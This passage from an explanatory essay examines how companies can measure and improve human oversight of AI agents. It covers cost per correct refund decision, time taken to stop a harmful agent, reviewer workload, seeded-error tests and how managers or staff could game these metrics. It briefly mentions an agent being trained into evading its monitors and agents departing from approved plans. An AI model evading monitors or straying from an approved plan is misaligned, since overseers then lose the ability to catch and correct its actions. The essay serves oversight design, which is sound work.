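The refund company can combine these results in one figure, the cost per correct decision. It adds reviewers' wages to the losses from missed errors and divides the total by the number of correct decisions. Using the costs and detection rates from the earlier example:

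| | 3 minutes per review | 1.5 minutes per review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-minutes per decision | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 9,884 | 9,848 | 9,800 |
| Wages per correct decision | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Wages and losses per correct decision | $2.17 | $2.52 | $3.06 |

As before, counting the losses makes the longer reviews the cheapest option. The company has to estimate those losses from seeds and audits.

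A manager can still lower the average cost per refund without improving anything. Adding 10,000 simple refunds that the agent always gets right would cut it from $2.17 to $1.08, so comparisons have to use the same mix of cases. The manager could also underprice errors or leave out losses that fall on customers. Finance staff, or someone else who gains nothing from shorter reviews, should set those prices. Rare disasters need a separate limit, because an average over 10,000 ordinary refunds would hide them.

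### How quickly people can stop an agent

A shorter time is an improvement when it measures how long a harmful action continues. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody ended the run for another two and a half hours. A company that recorded only the time from the flag to the review would have reported three minutes.

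This measure also shows when reviewers have too much to do. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company could shorten the recorded time by letting other agents close the flags, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those flags separately.

### Changing the reviewers' work

Measuring oversight doesn't give reviewers more time or attention. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, the Gradient Institute warns that agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any failure reveals it. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer based on the risk of the cases, and tracking how long cases wait, how long each review takes and how often reviewers catch seeded errors. When the load passes the limit, the organisation has to slow the work down,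 pause less important agents or add reviewers. For the refund team, a sudden rise in escalations would then lead to a longer queue or more staff, never to shorter reviews.

The Gradient Institute also suggests measuring how workload affects reviewers by having people decide past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load. Its other recommendations are to give reviewers the authority to stop an agent and undo its actions, to reserve some decisions for people so that they keep their skills, and to keep oversight scores out of the agents' training, because training on them could teach an agent to evade its monitors.

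Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* concentrates on the reviewer's attention. A reviewer could write down her own decision before seeing the agent's, which makes her less likely to follow it automatically. She could review a batch of related actions once it is finished instead of approving each one. The paper also proposes enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the AI, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer who missed an error planted as a test would take a break, change tasks or retrain.

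Two of the most common proposals are to ask people to review plans more than single actions, and to save approval prompts for irreversible actions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but nobody has shown that reviewing plans stops more harm, and an agent can depart from its plan. The second proposal has a clearer rationale, because a later audit can't undo the damage. The refund agent might ask before sending a large payment to a new bank account, but issue a $20 store credit without asking and leave it for the audit to check.

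Better interfaces can save time without making people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they had a long record of the agent's steps. A display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company could reasonably use such a display to shorten reviews, as long as it doesn't take its reviewers' confidence as proof that they catch more errors.

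Tracking reviewers' behaviour is riskier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The obvious signals can also be wrong. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that measured effort by typing would have marked the more careful people as idle. Those who fixed the defect also spent almost twice as long on the task, but a reviewer who knew her manager was tracking her time could leave a file open.

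Only some of these ideas have evidence from people overseeing agents. Researchers have tested seeded errors and new displays with such people, and Anthropic has tested an automatic check that replaces most prompts. The case for breaks, rotation and practice without the AI comes mainly from research on older automation and on human attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue for their list but did not test it, and some items, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, are their own new proposals. The Gradient Institute offers a framework for organisations to apply, but no experiments on its controls.

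### When the new measures cost too much or become targets

The seeds and audits in the refund example cost $1,400 a month, which adds 35% to the review bill. They are still worth buying if they stop the company from halving its review time, a mistake that would cost it $3,400 a month. The phone-case company loses only $30 on each error, so halving review time would save it $920 a month, and monthly checks would cost more than they could gain. It could run them twice a year for $2,800 and, if the results supported shorter reviews, save about $11,000. However, reviewers' performance could then decline for months before anyone noticed.

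The other objection is that people will chase the new numbers as they chased the old ones. This can happen at airports. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on planted images, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the planted images look like. A screener may also assume a bag is safe once the system tells her it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests with real items.

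The refund company could protect its measures in a similar way. Someone outside the team would choose the seeds and replace them often, and the company would report false alarms alongside detection. It could also plant errors in the audit sample to test the auditors. It should not base pay on individual scores, because they are unreliable and because a bonus would reward recognising seeds more than understanding refunds. Reviewers would still have an incentive to game the score, but they would have to open the files to find seeds, whereas a target of lower time per case gives them a reason not to.

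The seeds and audits would raise the refund team's human-minutes per decision from 0.6 to 0.81, so the company would also have to exclude testing time from its old target or drop the target.
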